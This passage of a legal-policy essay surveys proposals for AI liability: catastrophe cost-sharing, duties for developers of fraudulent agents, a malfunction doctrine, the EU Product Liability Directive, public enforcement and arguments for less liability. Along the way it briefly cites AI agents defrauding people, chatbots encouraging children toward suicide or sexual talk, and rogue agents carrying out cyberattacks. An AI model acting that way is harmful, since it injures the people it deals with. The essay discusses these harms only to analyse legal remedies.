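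Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes another way to cover losses that one company cannot pay. The other frontier companies would make up the difference, each in proportion to its riskiness. A formula could estimate riskiness from factors such as computing power and AI revenue. This would give victims a better chance of being paid. But a formula based only on computing power and revenue would not reward a company for making its models safer, and nobody would pay until after the catastrophe.

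### Fraudulent agents and obvious malfunctions

Ramakrishnan would rather change negligence law, starting with the rules that exclude most purely financial and emotional harm. Ramakrishnan imagines a famous stock trader whose parrot escapes and starts making plausible remarks about the market. Someone who loses money by following the parrot's advice has no claim against the trader. Under existing law, a stranger defrauded by a careless developer's AI agent has no claim against the developer either.

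Ramakrishnan proposes requiring developers to take reasonable care not to release agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it. New York's highest court took a similar step in 2023, when it allowed a fraud victim's claim against an investment bank that allegedly should have known an employee might commit fraud. Ramakrishnan thinks a general duty to avoid causing distress would go too far, because users could sue a developer for retiring a model they had grown attached to.

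This would help several kinds of victims who now have no claim, including people defrauded by an AI agent and children drawn into sexual conversations by a chatbot. It would do less for a supplier who loses orders because an AI purchasing agent made an ordinary mistake. Courts would therefore see more failures that resemble human wrongdoing, but would still miss equally expensive ones that resemble ordinary software errors.

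Ramakrishnan also proposes a malfunction doctrine, similar to one many states already have in products liability. A plaintiff who showed that a model had behaved in a clearly flawed way, such as encouraging a child to commit suicide, could reach a jury without further proof that the developer was careless. The jury could still side with the developer. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had taken reasonable care.

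The doctrine would make lawsuits cheaper, partly because plaintiffs would depend less on expert witnesses. Ramakrishnan points out that many people qualified to testify used to work for AI companies or need those companies' cooperation for their research. But plaintiffs would still have to prove that the model caused the injury.

It could also repeat the mistake judges made about accidents that "speak for themselves", which was to ignore how rare negligence is. Suppose one of ten equally sized developers is careless. Its model encourages suicide in 20 conversations a year, while each careful developer's model does so in four. The careless developer is responsible for 20 of the 56 conversations, or 36%, so a jury that inferred carelessness from the transcript alone would usually be wrong. If each careful developer could reduce its number to one, the careless developer's share would be 69%.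 Ramakrishnan thinks such behaviour is strong evidence of negligence, which is true only if reasonable care nearly eliminates it.

A plaintiff can show a malfunction with one shocking transcript, but may need thousands of decisions to show that a hiring tool is biased. The doctrine would therefore mostly help the kinds of victims who already sue.

Ramakrishnan also suggests that legislatures consider extra damages against a developer that loses a lawsuit after failing to investigate the harm, disclose it, or hire independent evaluators. That would give developers more of a financial reason to look for failures, but only for those that lead to a successful lawsuit.

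### Separate rules for separate uses

Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, argue that no single liability rule suits every use of AI. They would apply negligence, products liability, strict liability or a special statute, depending on the setting and the kind of harm. They also think courts can usually judge an AI system by its results or its maker's conduct, without understanding how it reached a decision.

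Separate rules for different kinds of AI would limit the damage from a skewed sample, because a standard that courts developed for companion chatbots would not automatically govern purchasing agents. But separate rules would not bring any purchasing-agent cases to court unless the rule for those agents also let people claim for financial loss. Plaintiffs would also have a reason to describe their cases so that the easiest rule applied, much as homeowners in the construction study learned to allege fraud instead of negligence. The count of AI cases by type would then partly reflect how lawyers chose to label them.

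The American Law Institute can consider AI failures that nobody has sued over. In 2024 it began a project on civil liability for AI, which will produce Principles rather than a Restatement. Principles can recommend rules for new problems, while a Restatement mainly summarizes rules that courts have already developed. The Institute has done this kind of work well before, when it corrected the error about accidents that "speak for themselves". But its recommendations aren't binding, and its members are mostly lawyers, judges and law professors, who probably know the litigated failures best.

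### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive already requires member countries to let people claim for injuries from defective products without proving carelessness, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) explains that people will also be able to claim for psychological harm, lost data and property damage of any amount. Manufacturers will remain responsible for defects that arise while they still control the product, such as those caused by failing to provide a security update.

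The directive also makes evidence easier to get. A claimant with a plausible case can ask a court to order disclosure, and if the company does not comply, the court will presume that the product was defective. Courts can also presume a defect after an "obvious malfunction", or when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions. These rules should ease the Catch-22 over internal evidence that Cen and colleagues describe. Countries must also publish their appeal courts' final judgments, which will give researchers better access to European cases, though not to settlements.

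The directive leaves out many harms that courts already miss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries to people but not for money the agent loses. Discrimination and privacy violations do not qualify by themselves, and businesses cannot bring claims. The directive is therefore closer to the reform in the table that helps only victims of type A. It will probably make physical and psychological injuries an even larger share of AI cases.

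According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), the new rules apply to products that companies put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. Models already in use will generally stay under the old rules, which date from 1985. Countries have until 9 December to change their own laws. By August, Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had done so and twelve others had drafts, with Germany, the Netherlands and Slovakia furthest along. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December. If a country misses the deadline, victims there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company.

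National laws will also differ. Germany plans to excuse a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, while Finland does not. This defence matters for AI models because they can behave in ways that nobody predicted. Researchers could use the difference between the two countries to estimate how many cases the defence removes. If the same model leads to more successful claims in Finland than in Germany, after allowing for the number of users and other legal differences, the defence may explain part of the gap.

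The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made it easier to prove ordinary fault-based claims, including some for discrimination. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers are divided over reviving such rules, and quotes a Green member as saying, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." Product liability already covers exploding chargers, so a biased hiring tool is a better argument for another law.

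### Public authorities and their records

Public authorities can sue without an injured client, as Florida did when it sued OpenAI. If an AI tool costs a million people $300 each, an attorney general can seek all $300 million in one case, even if the users agreed to private arbitration. American attorneys general can also often demand documents before they sue, which private plaintiffs usually cannot do. Public enforcement therefore removes more of the filters than any change to negligence law would.

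The authority still has to hear about the failure and find a law that the company broke. Voters elect most state attorneys general, who may gain more from a case about children than from one about a formula that underpays benefit claimants. An office could reduce this bias by investigating some companies at random, as the IRS does with a small share of tax returns.

Congress could also give public authorities more laws to enforce. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several senators from both parties are pushing to make the makers and users of advanced AI models civilly and criminally liable for misuse of the models. Rogue agents that carry out cyberattacks were among the senators' main concerns.

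Regulators' incident reports could help courts even if the number of lawsuits stayed the same. A judge deciding whether a chatbot company took reasonable care could use them to estimate how often similar failures happen, which is P in the Hand formula. But a company will report less if each report can help someone sue it. American transport law deals with this partly by keeping some reports out of court. Plaintiffs cannot use a railway's official accident report in a damages suit over the same accident, or the conclusions of the National Transportation Safety Board, though courts admit its investigators' factual findings.

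A possible compromise for AI would let courts see failure rates across the industry but not use a company's own report to prove that it was careless. The rates would still be too low if companies failed to look for incidents, and a plaintiff might lose the best evidence in the case.

### The case for less liability

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, agrees that courts see a poor sample but draws the opposite conclusion. Its paper *America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership* describes regulation by litigation as "selection bias producing fragmentary, delayed signals". The paper argues that vague duties of care would attract lawsuits designed to force a settlement, and that small companies would be least able to defend themselves.

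A company may settle a case it would probably win because fighting it would cost more. Suppose a company would spend $2 million defending a claim that has a 10% chance of costing it another $5 million. Its expected loss from fighting is $2.5 million, so it would rather settle for $1 million. Competitors that hear of the payment may remove a useful feature, even though no judge has found anything wrong with it. A vague legal standard makes this worse because a company cannot be confident that even a weak claim will fail. There would then be more lawsuits but little more evidence about which AI systems are dangerous.

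R Street also says driverless cars are about ten times safer than human drivers. If that is right, a lawsuit that delayed them could cause more deaths than it prevented. Weil responds to a related argument by Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas, who thinks that it is too early to rely on existing tort law for AI and that conflicting state rules would hurt smaller developers.

R Street's figures on cost are less convincing. It estimates that lawyers and administration absorb 70 to 80 cents of every dollar spent on the tort system, whereas Shavell's survey of the research suggests a figure closer to 50. R Street also complains that arbitration clauses and restrictions on class actions keep real AI harms out of court, but reducing liability would not bring those harms into court. It would rely on testing and disclosure for high-risk systems, voluntary certification, and existing consumer-protection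 and civil-rights laws. Disclosure could improve the sample, but people enforce the existing laws largely through courts, where many of the same filters apply.

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, expects courts to extend liability to AI whether or not legislatures act. Ball's suggestions include protecting developers that meet a recognized safety standard, and letting developers and business customers agree by contract who pays for an agent's mistakes, with AI systems negotiating the terms. Ball does not expect such contracts to deal with catastrophes. They also cannot bind a stranger whom the agent injures, unless a statute takes away that person's right to sue. For ordinary financial losses, though, a contract could provide compensation that is usually unavailable under negligence law, and allow a $300 claim to be paid without a lawsuit. If the companies disclosed their records of those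 payments, the records would be a better guide to small failures than any court docket.
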